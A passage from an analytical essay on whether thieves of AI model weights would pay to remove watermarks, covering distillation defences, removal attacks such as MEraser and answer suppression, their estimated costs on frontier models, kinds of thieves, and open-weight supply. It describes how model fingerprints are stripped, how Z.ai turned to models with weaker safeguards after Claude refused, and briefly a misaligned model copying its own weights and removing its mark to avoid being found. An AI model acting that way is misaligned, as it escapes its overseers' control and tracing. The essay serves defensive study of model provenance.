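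*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine versions of such defences on a student that learned from 10,000 of a teacher's answers. Rewording the answers made little difference. Replacing 30% of them with wrong ones reduced the teacher's mathematics performance for customers by almost a quarter, but lowered the student's score by only about one point. The only defence with a large effect was giving the final answer without the reasoning. It reduced the student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4%, but it also reduced the teacher's from 78.4% to 12.6% and didn't lower the student's programming score. Jiang tested only one pair of fairly small, related models, so other students might be easier to disrupt.

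Jiang also assumed the simplest possible attacker, who asks each question once and trains on the answers. Results can depend heavily on that assumption, as Libon and colleagues show with a defence that steers the teacher towards words likely to harm a student. In the original tests, the defence lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. Most of the protection disappeared when the attacker could send more queries or had slightly more control over how the service responded.

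They also point out that honest customers ask again when they get a wrong answer, so an attacker who does the same uses the service no more heavily than they do. The more a defence worsens the answers, the more repeated questions the company must expect from everyone, and the harder it is to single out the attacker.

Libon and colleagues recommend testing defences against an attacker whose budget reflects the "next-best alternative", such as training a comparable model from scratch. This retraining standard also applies to distillation. An attacker who can download a good open-weight model would spend no more on distilling than the improvement over that model is worth.

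Javaheri and colleagues found a different weakness in the usual tests, which measure the student immediately after distillation. In their experiments, the same defence seemed to work at that point, but the damage to the student almost vanished after reinforcement learning. The damage lasted only when the defence was strong enough to ruin the teacher's answers too. Even the mildest setting reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, which they think is probably too much for a commercial service. Their students were small and worked only on mathematics. If the result holds for large models, a defence mainly raises the cost of a later training stage that a serious competitor would pay for anyway.

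Anthropic's measures against distillation include replacing parts of Claude's visible reasoning with summaries. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's tests found that its measures clearly reduced a student model's gains in coding and hacking, with mixed results in biology, but the company called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. Javaheri and colleagues count these tests among those that stop before reinforcement learning, so the measures' benefit may be smaller than it appears.

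Refusing to answer in a narrow field has worked better, at least once. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 and gave up because of the model's safeguards. Z.ai's employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. If a nearly equal teacher is available elsewhere, a company can therefore protect its own model without raising the overall cost of distillation much.

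Altering answers only for suspicious accounts, as the agencies propose, would spare most honest customers. But it depends on identifying those accounts, and the campaigns spread their requests over thousands of accounts, often mixed with ordinary traffic. Customers wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why.

### Why better defences would raise the removal budget

Several leading open-weight models come from companies that the agencies accuse of distillation. The agencies write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of the current open-weight leader. If that data made Kimi better, anyone who downloads the model gets the improvement without paying. This is probably the main way distillation lowers the removal budget for a thief without a training team.

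It also means that the open-weight alternative depends partly on how well closed developers protect their models. In the earlier example, the stolen model was worth $120 million, the open-weight model 111 at a cost of 1, and the distilled model 115 at a cost of 3. Removing the mark did damage worth 2. Better defences could change the figures in stages (in millions of dollars):

| Situation | Open-weight: value gap plus cost | Distilled: value gap plus cost | Removal budget |
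|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Distilling costs 10 instead of 3 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| Open-weight models are also worse (105), and so are students built on them (112) | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| Nobody can distil, and open-weight models are worth 100 | 21 | none | 19 |

Making distillation more expensive raises the thief's budget for removing the mark by only a limited amount at first, because the thief can still download the open-weight model. The budget rises much further once open-weight models fall behind. If the mark costs $7 million to remove, the thief prefers the distilled model in the first row and removes the mark in the other three.

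Better defences against distillation would also make theft more attractive. In the earlier example, stealing the model and removing its watermark cost 9 in total, while the gain over the distilled model was only 8. In the second row of the table the gain is 10, so theft becomes worthwhile. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's risk report lists defences against distillation among the reasons why the incentive to steal weights is growing.

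The size of the effect would depend on who is right about the value of distillation. If it is the core of these companies' strategy, as the agencies say, effective defences could widen the gap a great deal. If Lambert is right, the budget might rise only a little. If Interconnected is right, it might rise for a while and then fall as Chinese companies find other data.

The change would also take time. Defences can't make an open-weight model worse after its release, so a thief who steals a model tomorrow can still use Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. The budget would start to rise as closed models improved and the next open-weight releases failed to keep up. By then, an owner may already have chosen a watermark suited to a smaller gap.

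## Removal attacks judged by whether the cleaned model still beats the alternative

A smaller budget stops a thief only if removing the watermark would exceed it or damage the model too much. Studies of removal attacks rarely report what the attack costs, but most report how much ability the model loses. They usually call an attack successful if this loss stays within a fixed limit, regardless of what other models the thief could have used.

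### Replacing the fixed limit

Researchers usually let a removal attack lower a model's accuracy by up to five percentage points, but they adjust this limit, which can change the result. In *Neural Dehydration*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked ten watermarks in small image classifiers. Their attack uses the classifier's own weights to reconstruct pictures that resemble those planted as the watermark, then trains the classifier to forget them. Because the attacker had so little data (on CIFAR-10, 1,000 labelled pictures, or 2% of the training set), they let the classifier lose up to 10% of its accuracy. The attack defeated all ten watermarks under that limit, but would have defeated eight under a five-point limit.

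Suppose the thief can download a classifier with 90% accuracy. Six of the ten cleaned classifiers were more accurate than that (one by only 0.1 points), while the other four scored 86% to 88.5%. The thief would have no use for those four, although the paper counts all four as successful attacks.

The formula for the removal budget leads to a test that takes the alternative into account. An attack succeeds if the cleaned model beats the best alternative by more than the removal costs:

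$$(V - d) - A > K.$$

As before, *V* is the stolen model's value, *d* is the damage from removal, *A* is the net value of the best alternative, and *K* is the cost of removal. Removal is worthwhile only if *K* + *d* is also less than the expected loss from tracing.

In the earlier example, the stolen model is worth $120 million, which is $8 million more than the distilled model. An attack that preserves 95% of the stolen model's value passes the test if it costs less than $2 million. An attack that preserves 90% fails even if it is free, because the cleaned model is worth less than the distilled one.

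The new test can also be more lenient than a fixed limit. An attack that destroys a fifth of the stolen model's value still leaves $96 million. If the best alternative is worth only $59 million, the thief would pay up to $37 million for the attack. The 20% drop in accuracy that counted as a success for the ArmSSL watermark might not deter such a thief.

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368 on the Progress Index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is free to download, scores 337. Because the gap is narrow, a thief who stole a marked copy of Fable 5.2 would have to preserve at least 91.6% of its score during removal to match Kimi, before counting any cost of removal. At 92%, the cleaned model would score about 339, practically level with Kimi. At 90%, it would score about 331, and the thief would do better to download Kimi.

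This example illustrates the logic but is not a measurement. Index points and the utility scores in removal studies are on different scales, and a percentage of an index score depends on where the index's zero is set. If Artificial Analysis subtracted 100 points from every model's score, the gaps between models would stay the same, but 92% of Fable's new score would be about 247, almost ten points ahead of Kimi's 237.

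### Attacks that use up the lead

Two studies from 2025 report how well their attacks on language models work and how much ability the models keep afterwards. Most of the marks they attacked are secret questions with planted answers, which the model memorises during extra training.

*MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removes the mark by fine-tuning the stolen model in two rounds. The first uses 300 questions paired with unrelated answers, which breaks the memorised links between the secret questions and their answers but also worsens the model's performance. The second uses 600 ordinary examples to restore that performance. The thief doesn't need to know the secret questions or answers. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and mark, and in all of them, none of the secret questions produced its secret answer afterwards. The models had between 125 million and 13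 billion parameters, and most had 7 billion.

The paper describes the damage as slight, but its more detailed results for Mistral-7B are mixed. Across five benchmarks, the model kept on average 96% of its scores after removal of the Chain & Hash mark and 90% after removal of the UTF mark. On one of these benchmarks, a test of logical inference with three possible answers, accuracy fell from 48% to 40%, a loss of about half the model's advantage over the 33% expected from guessing.

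Nasery and colleagues attacked ten identification schemes on models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their attacks run while the thief's service answers questions and don't change the weights. Some suppress the words that the model is most confident about, since these may be a planted answer. Another refuses questions that look like gibberish, as some secret questions do. The team measured success by the share of secret questions that no longer identify the model, and utility by the average score on four benchmarks, relative to the score before the attack.

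The next table applies the percentages from both studies to the index scores, with the same warning about scales:

| Mark | Attack | Questions that no longer work | Utility kept | Same share of 368 | Lead over 337 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to random-looking questions (MergePrint) | Refusing such questions | 100% | 100% | 368 | 31 |
| Random answers to natural questions (Chain & Hash) | MEraser | 100% | 96% | 353 | 16 |
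| Unlikely answers to natural questions (Perinucleus) | Suppressing answers | 100% | over 95% | over 350 | over 13 |
| Statistical pattern in replies about health (Domain Specific Watermarks) | Suppressing the pattern | 65% | 92% | 339 | 2 |
| Short phrases edited into the weights (FPEdit) | Suppressing answers | about 90% | about 90% | 331 | −6 |
| Rarely trained tokens (UTF) | MEraser | 100% | 90% | 331 | −6 |

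Under a 10% limit, the attacks in the last two rows would succeed or come very close. They are worthless to a thief who can download a model that scores 337 points. The attack on the health pattern leaves the cleaned model with such a small lead that almost any cost would cancel it.

That attack's 65% success rate also makes it look more effective than it is, because the other 35% of replies still gave a result that unmarked text should give less than 1% of the time. An owner who sent 100 questions would expect about 35 such replies from the stolen model and about one from an innocent model. The thief would therefore lose most of the lead and still be easy to trace. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could strengthen the evidence with more queries, and consider this scheme more secure than those based on memorised answers.

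### Attacks that leave most of the lead

The attacks in the first three rows of the table cause much less damage, and standard techniques sometimes cause none that a simple test can detect. In the MEraser study, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 300 ordinary examples completely removed Chain & Hash and improved the model's perplexity from 6.7 to 4.4. Merging the model with a free mathematics model removed UTF and a third mark, and also improved perplexity. Unlike fine-tuning, merging requires a compatible model, which is unlikely to exist for a closed model with its own architecture.

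Zhang and colleagues assume that the thief wants to spend less than 10% of the original training cost. Their attack probably costs far less than that. They used four consumer graphics processors (GPUs) and don't report the running time, but their settings allow an estimate. At most, they went through the 300 mismatched examples 50 times and the 600 ordinary ones 10 times, or 21,000 examples in total. If each has 1,000 tokens, the rule of thumb used earlier for distillation gives

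$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (2.1 \times 10^{7}) \approx 8.8 \times 10^{17}$$

operations. A consumer GPU that manages 5 × 10¹³ useful operations per second would need about five hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $10. Even if the estimate is too low by a factor of 100, the attack fits into almost any budget.

The smaller baseline therefore doesn't make a weak mark such as Chain & Hash effective. Damage to the model or doubt about whether the attack has worked could still protect the owner.

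Low cost also helps the thief reduce doubt about whether the removal method is reliable. Twelve successes in twelve trials are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, which is too high for the thief in the earlier example. At $10 each, the 59 practice runs that thief needed would cost $590, plus a similar amount to plant the watermarks to practice on.

The attacks by Nasery and colleagues have a different weakness because they leave the weights marked. If a court gives the owner access to the stolen file, the owner can run the model without the thief's filters and ask the secret questions. These attacks also add computing costs for as long as the service runs. Screening incoming questions with a small model adds little to the bill, but one of the stronger attacks generates several draft answers to identify which words to suppress. The paper doesn't report how much this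 adds to the cost of a reply. A thief with many customers might find it cheaper to change the weights once.

### Marks that have survived so far

Newer schemes try to avoid the fixed answers that make a mark easy to attack. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on more than 300 short texts about six invented people in two families. To check a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of each text and measures how closely its continuation matches the second half. The score is the probability that the model matches a random text from this collection more closely than a random text from outside it. A marked model scored 100%, and an unmarked Llama-2-7B scored 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

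KinGuard's score stayed near 100% when the marked model was merged with a mathematics model. Fine-tuning on three public datasets lowered it to 92–100% on a Qwen model, 73–81% on Llama 3 and 62–98% on Llama 2. The lowest score, 62%, is only seven points above the unmarked model's. Xu and colleagues report a score for just one unmarked model, so it is hard to tell whether that gap would convince a court.

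*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) uses 100 ordinary news texts as the mark. The owner checks whether the suspect model assigns these texts a higher probability than slightly altered versions, compared with a reference model trained on similar texts. The mark survived merging even when the marked model contributed only 10% of the blend. After fine-tuning, the owner could recognise between 15% and 98% of the texts, depending on the model and the data, at a 5% false alarm rate.

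Comparing the cleaned model with the thief's alternative would rule out some of the pruning attacks on EverTracer but not others. Deleting the parts of the network with the smallest weights left only 13% of EverTracer's texts recognisable. But in the MEraser study, the same amount of this pruning raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 4.8 to 8.4, so a thief with a good alternative probably wouldn't use it. Random pruning raised perplexity only to 5.8 in that study, and it still left just 27% of EverTracer's texts recognisable.

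EverTracer also needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to each token. A thief can withhold these from customers at no cost and without damaging the model. The owner would then have to obtain the weights to run the check.

*Prompt2Fingerprint*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), instead aims to reduce the work of giving every licensee a separate mark. It trains a second network that turns a written description of a mark into a small change to the weights. The mark is again a secret question with a planted answer. On each model tested, at least 96% of 300 new marks worked, and most survived quantisation and fine-tuning.

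| Scheme | Attacks in the main experiments | Attacks not tried there |
|---|---|---|
| KinGuard | Fine-tuning, merging, deleting characters from the owner's questions | MEraser, pruning, distillation, suppressing answers |
| EverTracer | Fine-tuning, merging, pruning, deleting characters from the owner's questions | MEraser, distillation, suppressing answers |
| Prompt2Fingerprint | Fine-tuning, quantisation | MEraser, merging, pruning, distillation, suppressing answers |

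The absence of MEraser is the most important gap, since Zhenhua Xu and Meng Han co-wrote the papers on MEraser, EverTracer and KinGuard. The EverTracer paper names resistance to MEraser as an open question, and the later KinGuard paper doesn't answer it. Prompt2Fingerprint looks the most vulnerable, because MEraser and answer suppression both target planted answers. KinGuard may or may not be vulnerable. Its check doesn't depend on one exact answer, but training repeats the family texts 300 times, so the model may memorise them.

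These results give little information about *K*, the cost of the cheapest attack that works. Even if a mark survives one cheap attack, such as fine-tuning on 52,000 examples, another attack with 900 examples might remove it.

### From small models to frontier models

An attack like MEraser would probably still cost little on a much larger model. If the stolen model had 3 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, and used 50 billion of them for each token, one data-centre processor could do the calculations for the same 21 million tokens in about four and a half hours. Memory is the bigger problem, because at two bytes per parameter the weights alone would fill 75 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Renting 100 processors for a full day at $2 an hour each would cost $4,800, which is still less than 0.1% of a $6 million budget.

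Practice runs would cost more, mainly because of the time they take. At $4,800 each, 59 runs cost about $280,000. If each took a day and the thief did them one after another, they would use up two months of a lead worth $3 million a month. To avoid that delay, the thief would have to run many of them at once.

This assumes that 900 examples are still enough, which nobody has shown. MEraser worked on every model up to 13 billion parameters, but a model with 3 trillion is more than 200 times as large. A larger model can also hold more marks, and the owner needs only a few of them to survive.

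The damage a removal attack does to a model is harder to predict than the attack's cost. Nasery and colleagues found that larger models lost less utility when the attacks suppressed likely words, which helps the thief. But their largest models had only about 8 billion parameters, and they didn't test models that use tools or reason at length before answering. The 92% figure for the health pattern comes from a model with 1 billion parameters.

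Short benchmark questions may also miss the damage that matters most. Much of a frontier model's value lies in long tasks, where small errors add up. A model that completes each step correctly 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake finishes about 37% of 100-step tasks. If removing the watermark lowers its reliability to 98.5% per step, it finishes only about 22%. The thief's customers would get about two fifths fewer completed tasks, but a benchmark of single steps would show a loss of only half a percentage point.

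A thief may find such damage hard to repair. Zhang and colleagues restored their models with public conversations, and using 1,000 instead of 600 improved three of the four scores they compared. Public conversations may be good enough for a 7-billion-parameter model, but they are unlikely to restore skills that a frontier developer built with private data and long reinforcement learning. A gentler attack, though, might never damage those skills. Without tests on large models, neither the owner nor the thief can know whether removing the watermark would cause this damage.

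### What a study would have to report

None of the language-model results can be used directly in the revised test, because the researchers watermarked open-weight models, as Christ and colleagues did with OPT. The best alternative to the cleaned model is therefore the original, which is free and has no watermark. To simulate the theft of a closed model, a study would have to treat the original as unavailable and compare the cleaned model with the best other model the thief could download or distil.

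Both models would have to be tested on the same tasks, including long ones of the kind customers pay for. An average score can hide the loss of the one skill that made the model worth stealing. In the study by Nasery and colleagues, suppressing likely words reduced performance most on short factual questions. That result would matter more to a thief selling a trivia service than the average over four benchmarks.

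The study would also need to report all the processor hours, data and failed attempts that went into the attack, and any extra computation per reply. It should also give the number of days the attack took, because the stolen model's lead over the alternatives shrinks while the thief works. For the watermark, it should estimate the chance that an owner who can send thousands of queries, or inspect the weights, still recognises the model. The share of individual queries that fail to reveal the watermark doesn't measure this, as the 65% result shows.

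A thief can choose how aggressively to attack, so a curve of removal success against model quality is more useful than a single pair of numbers. Nasery and colleagues already plot such curves for their attacks. Adding the alternative's score to the same chart would show which settings leave a model worth using. The chart should also include the raw scores and the date of the comparison, so that readers can repeat the test when a better open-weight model comes out.

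## Thieves for whom an open model is a poor substitute

Comparing a cleaned model with the best free one makes sense only if the thief wants roughly what general benchmarks measure. Many thieves probably do, but some steal models for other reasons, and a general score is a poor guide to what they would lose by switching to an open-weight model.

Banerjee lists several motives for stealing a model and is sceptical of the commercial ones, partly because a thief who sells access to a released model can't match the owner's prices. Selling access to an unreleased model looks more promising, but Banerjee expects the owner to respond by releasing its best model and undercutting the thief. A rival developer also learns little from the weights, because they reveal the model's architecture but not how the owner trained it.

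Banerjee takes other motives more seriously. A thief could train away a model's safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. A country that trails in AI could steal a model that its developer still uses only internally. Banerjee imagines a future "GPT-8" that makes AI research five times as fast, which could let the country leap ahead. A free model with nearly the same benchmark scores would be a poor substitute if it sped up research much less.

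### Five thieves

The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars. As before, the removal budget is the smaller of the expected loss from tracing and the stolen model's advantage, minus the damage from removal.

| Thief | Best alternative | Advantage of the stolen model | Expected loss from tracing | Damage from removal | Removal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap reseller | Open-weight model | 4 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
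| Start-up building a product | Paid access or an open-weight model | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rival laboratory | Its own model, improved by distillation | 300 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Criminal group | Open-weight model without safeguards | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| State that runs the model in secret | Best domestic or open-weight model | 500 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The cheap reseller competes on price, and open-weight models keep that price low. Patience (2026) writes in the newsletter *Patience on AI* that they "don't need to win market share to set the price". One of the newsletter's examples is Muse Spark Open, a Meta model that runs on two desktop computers. The reseller could charge more for a better model, but can't advertise it by name without inviting the owner to test it. If the reseller hides the name, few customers will pay the leader's price for a model they have never heard of.

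The start-up can buy access to the closed model from its owner and get the same quality, so stealing saves at most the difference between the owner's bill and the cost of hosting a stolen copy. If the bill is $3 million and hosting costs $2 million, the theft is worth at most $1 million, however far open-weight models trail. It is worth even less if an open-weight model can do the job. The start-up could lose its investors and customers if the theft were traced, but it has so little to gain from stealing that making the copy untraceable would hardly be worth the expense.

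### A rival laboratory

A rival laboratory may not be able to buy what it needs, because developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Suppose the stolen model makes research five times as fast, as in Banerjee's example, while the laboratory's best alternative makes it two and a half times as fast. Over a four-month lead, the laboratory makes 20 months' worth of ordinary progress instead of ten. If a month of ordinary research costs $30 million, the advantage is worth $300 million. This estimate is probably too high, because experiments also need computing time, and the stolen model doesn't give the laboratory more processors.

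If the laboratory only uses the stolen model internally, the owner has nothing to query and can't trace it. But the laboratory will want to sell what it develops, and a new model trained on the stolen model's answers may carry traces of the watermark.

The penalty could be severe. In July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) answered a question about threats by senior American officials to investigate Chinese AI companies for distillation and perhaps sanction them for stealing intellectual property. Officials who would sanction companies for distillation are unlikely to be more lenient about stolen weights. A 5% chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of $100 million, which leaves a budget of $90 million after the damage from removal. That is more than 18,000 times the $4,800 estimated earlier for an attack on a frontier-sized model, so a good open-weight model doesn't help the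 owner much against this thief.

### Criminals and states

A criminal group that wants to break into computer networks can download an open-weight model and train it to stop refusing. A stolen model is worth more to the group only if it succeeds where the free one fails, which is plausible because open-weight models trail further in hacking than in general ability. But the group has little reason to care about the watermark. It runs the model on machines the owner can't query, and a detected watermark would identify the model, not the people using it. The group's members also risk prison for the attacks, so a further charge of stealing a model adds little. Training away the safeguards might weaken the watermark by accident, but the group wouldn't pay extra to weaken it.

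The state in the table gains the most from the theft and has the least to fear from the watermark. If it runs the model on an isolated network, the owner will probably never get to check it for the mark. Like the earlier thief who ran the model in-house, the state would lose more by damaging the model than by leaving the mark in place. The retraining standard fails here too, because a mark that would cost a billion dollars to remove doesn't stop a thief who has no need to remove it.

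That changes if the state publishes the model or offers it as a service, because the owner could then check it. Banerjee points out that it would hurt a state diplomatically if the world knew it had stolen a leading American model. A state that sells the model to another government no longer controls who can test the file, so it takes a similar but smaller risk.

Apart from avoiding tracing, a secretive state might want the mark gone because many marks are planted behaviours, and a state that suspects one may worry about others, such as deliberate errors in military work. This worry makes the marked model less valuable to the state, which could justify spending money on cleaning it. However, an attack that removes a known type of mark wouldn't necessarily remove a hidden behaviour of another type.

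Banerjee adds that developers would tighten their security after a theft, so an attacker may get only one chance. A state therefore has reason to wait for an unusually valuable model. The model it steals could then be much further ahead of open models than closed models are on average.

Two other attackers on Banerjee's list can't substitute an open-weight model for the stolen one. An activist who wants to make a closed model public gains nothing from a model that is already public, and doesn't need to hide where the file came from. The other attacker is a misaligned model that copies its own weights to computers nobody monitors. It might remove its watermark to avoid being found, but its budget for doing so wouldn't depend on what other models can do.

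### How a small gap can be worth a lot

Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a model with no close substitute. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before others found them. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model similar to Claude Opus 4.6. The model had nevertheless found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An outsider who wanted this ability could not download the model or buy access to it.

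The improvement behind this may not have been unusual. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi thinks Mythos was roughly on trend, given its size and the time since earlier models, but had crossed a threshold in hacking. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* also calls this a threshold effect. A steady rise in ability can cause a sudden rise in value if a partly completed task is worth nothing.

Tests of long attacks show how this can happen. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute found that the model continued the trend of improvement on short hacking puzzles and improved significantly on simulated attacks with many steps. On one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).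 A model that fails ten times could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, so the comparison with any single model is weak evidence. But if a criminal group needs complete control of a network, a model that usually stops a few steps short may be almost useless to it.

The size of the gap depended on what the thief wanted to do. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a weakness into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (uncertainty range 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

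The evidence is much less clear on finding flaws than on producing working attacks. Twenty-one organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May 2026 than the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The start-up AISLE says that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos. So in April 2026, a thief may have had a decent free alternative for finding flaws, but had none for producing working attacks.

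Competition can also make a small gap between models matter more. Suppose a stolen model can find 100 flaws in a bank's software and a free model can find 90 of them. If the bank has already used the free model to find and fix those 90, the free model is useless to an attacker, but the stolen model can still find the other ten.

Even a thief with the best model may find little left to exploit if defenders have already used good enough models on their software. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked, had reportedly already used several AI tools when they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

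Ordinary markets sometimes reward the leader in a similar way. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that he and many others still pay for the most intelligent model even though open-weight ones have improved. A seller with such customers may lose most of them if its model falls to second place, even by a few points. The lead is then worth nearly all the revenue from those customers until another model overtakes it.

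Restricting a model for safety also weakens one of Banerjee's arguments. A developer that was only waiting for a good launch date can undercut a thief by releasing its model at once. But if a developer held a model back because of its hacking ability, releasing it without safeguards would add to the danger. A thief who sells access to such a model may therefore face no legal competitor. Hacking ability is also in demand. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that models like Mythos have worried the Chinese government and prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions.

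### Where open models are good enough

Mythos is an extreme case, and most buyers of AI don't need anything like it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open-weight models for repetitive work, such as automated office processes and the routine parts of new AI products. Lambert says that companies often set up an open-weight model once and never replace it if it performs well enough. Someone who serves this market therefore has little to gain from a better model, whether or not it is stolen.

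The same essays are less favourable to open-weight models in other markets. Interconnects predicts that closed models will dominate wherever people keep bringing new problems, as professionals do with an AI assistant. Closed models tend to be more reliable than open-weight models with similar benchmark scores. Their developers may also be able to train them on feedback from people who use them at work, which open-weight developers mostly don't receive because others run their models. Lambert thinks open-weight models are most likely to keep up in coding, where developers can draw on public code and check results automatically.

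These are one well-informed observer's judgements, and some are forecasts. If they are right, the reseller and the start-up have good alternatives for most of their work, but it doesn't follow that most thieves do. Someone whose task an open-weight model already handles has little reason to steal, so thieves are more likely to have unusual needs. Even if open-weight models could do 95% of commercial tasks, most of the thieves an owner faces might want a model for the other 5%.

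### If developers stop publishing weights

Open-weight models remain an alternative only as long as someone keeps paying to develop them and giving them away. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, explains that many Chinese developers publish their weights to gain users. Once a developer has enough users, it may prefer to charge them. According to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), Alibaba launched the model in November 2026 with closed weights, unlike its earlier flagship models.

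Interconnects argues that the supply of open-weight models depends entirely on economics and that their Chinese developers could run short of money as early as late 2026. The effect on their models would show three to nine months later. An owner who chooses a watermark now would therefore see little warning in the benchmarks before a thief's open-weight alternative got worse.

American companies have moved in the opposite direction. In October 2026, Meta published Muse Spark Open and the start-up Reflection introduced its first model, Beam. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that these releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open-weight models. Without them, more than 20 Chinese models would have been better than the best Western one. Having more publishers makes the supply less dependent on any single company or government.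 But Patience points out that Meta earns nothing directly from its open model, and Meta could change its mind as Alibaba did.

Governments could also restrict open-weight models. American politicians debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, have signed a letter supporting open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* still predicts a ban after the first serious disaster involving such a model, because politicians rarely make sacrifices to prevent a disaster but react strongly after one. According to Interconnects, bans are impossible to implement because a developer in another country could train and publish a similar model.

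How a ban affects a thief depends on what it covers. A law against using open-weight models would mainly affect people who obey the law and would do little to deter someone who has already stolen a model, though it might rule out the open-weight alternative for a thief with a public business to protect. A law against publishing weights would affect every thief if enough countries adopted it, because there would be no new open-weight models to download.

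### China's draft export controls

China matters most here because it produces the best open-weight models. Officials began discussing limits on foreign access in June 2026, with options ranging from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside the country, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. On October 16, the government published a draft that is much closer to simple registration.

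According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an analysis in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, the draft would restrict exports of a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ computing operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten best models. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the parameter limit. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, so it wouldn't affect the versions whose weights anyone can already download.

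New open releases would need a licence, but the government would grant it automatically. A commerce ministry spokesperson said companies could export such technology practically as soon as they reported it, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by 谢 and 黄 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. The proposal didn't stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters, less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

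It doesn't explain Alibaba's decision very well either. Qwen4-Max is over the limit at 2.4 trillion parameters, but an open release would have qualified for the automatic licence. Alibaba may have wanted to sell access without competing against free copies of its own model. It may also have expected stricter rules later. Automatic licensing would still give the government a record of new releases and a procedure that it could tighten.

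The controls could matter sooner to criminals than to resellers. 谢 and 黄 report that the draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict exports of AI technology for finding software flaws. It is unclear whether either rule would cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. If one does, Chinese developers might have to withhold such models or weaken that ability before publishing them, which would increase a stolen model's advantage for a criminal group even if the gap in general ability stayed the same.

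### Published models stay available but age

None of these changes would take away the weights that people have already downloaded. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of the many strong models that developers have published since LLaMA in February 2023. Even if every website removed these models, people could still share copies. A thief will therefore always have some open-weight alternative, but without new releases that alternative will fall further behind the best closed models.

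If Kimi K3.1 Pro remained the best open-weight model for another year, its lag would grow from 93 days to 458. Other developers could slow this by training it further, perhaps on answers from newer closed models. But they couldn't easily rebuild it with improvements, because developers of open-weight models rarely publish everything that went into training. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the full recipe for the data.

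A thief's budget for removing the watermark could rise before the gap in ability between the stolen model and open models does, because a thief who expects no more open releases expects the stolen model to stay ahead for longer. Suppose its lead is worth $3 million in the first month and loses a tenth of its value each month as customers move to newer closed models. If removal takes the first month and a new open-weight model ends the lead after three months, the thief has $5.1 million left to gain. If no such model appears for a year, that figure is $18.5 million. A credible announcement that open releases will stop would make removal more attractive at once, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro would be no worse than the day before.

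An open-weight model becomes less useful with age more quickly for some thieves than for others. A start-up that processes insurance claims could use the same model for years, because claims don't get harder to process when better models come out. The model would become less useful sooner to a criminal group searching for software flaws, because defenders can download it too and fix the flaws it finds.
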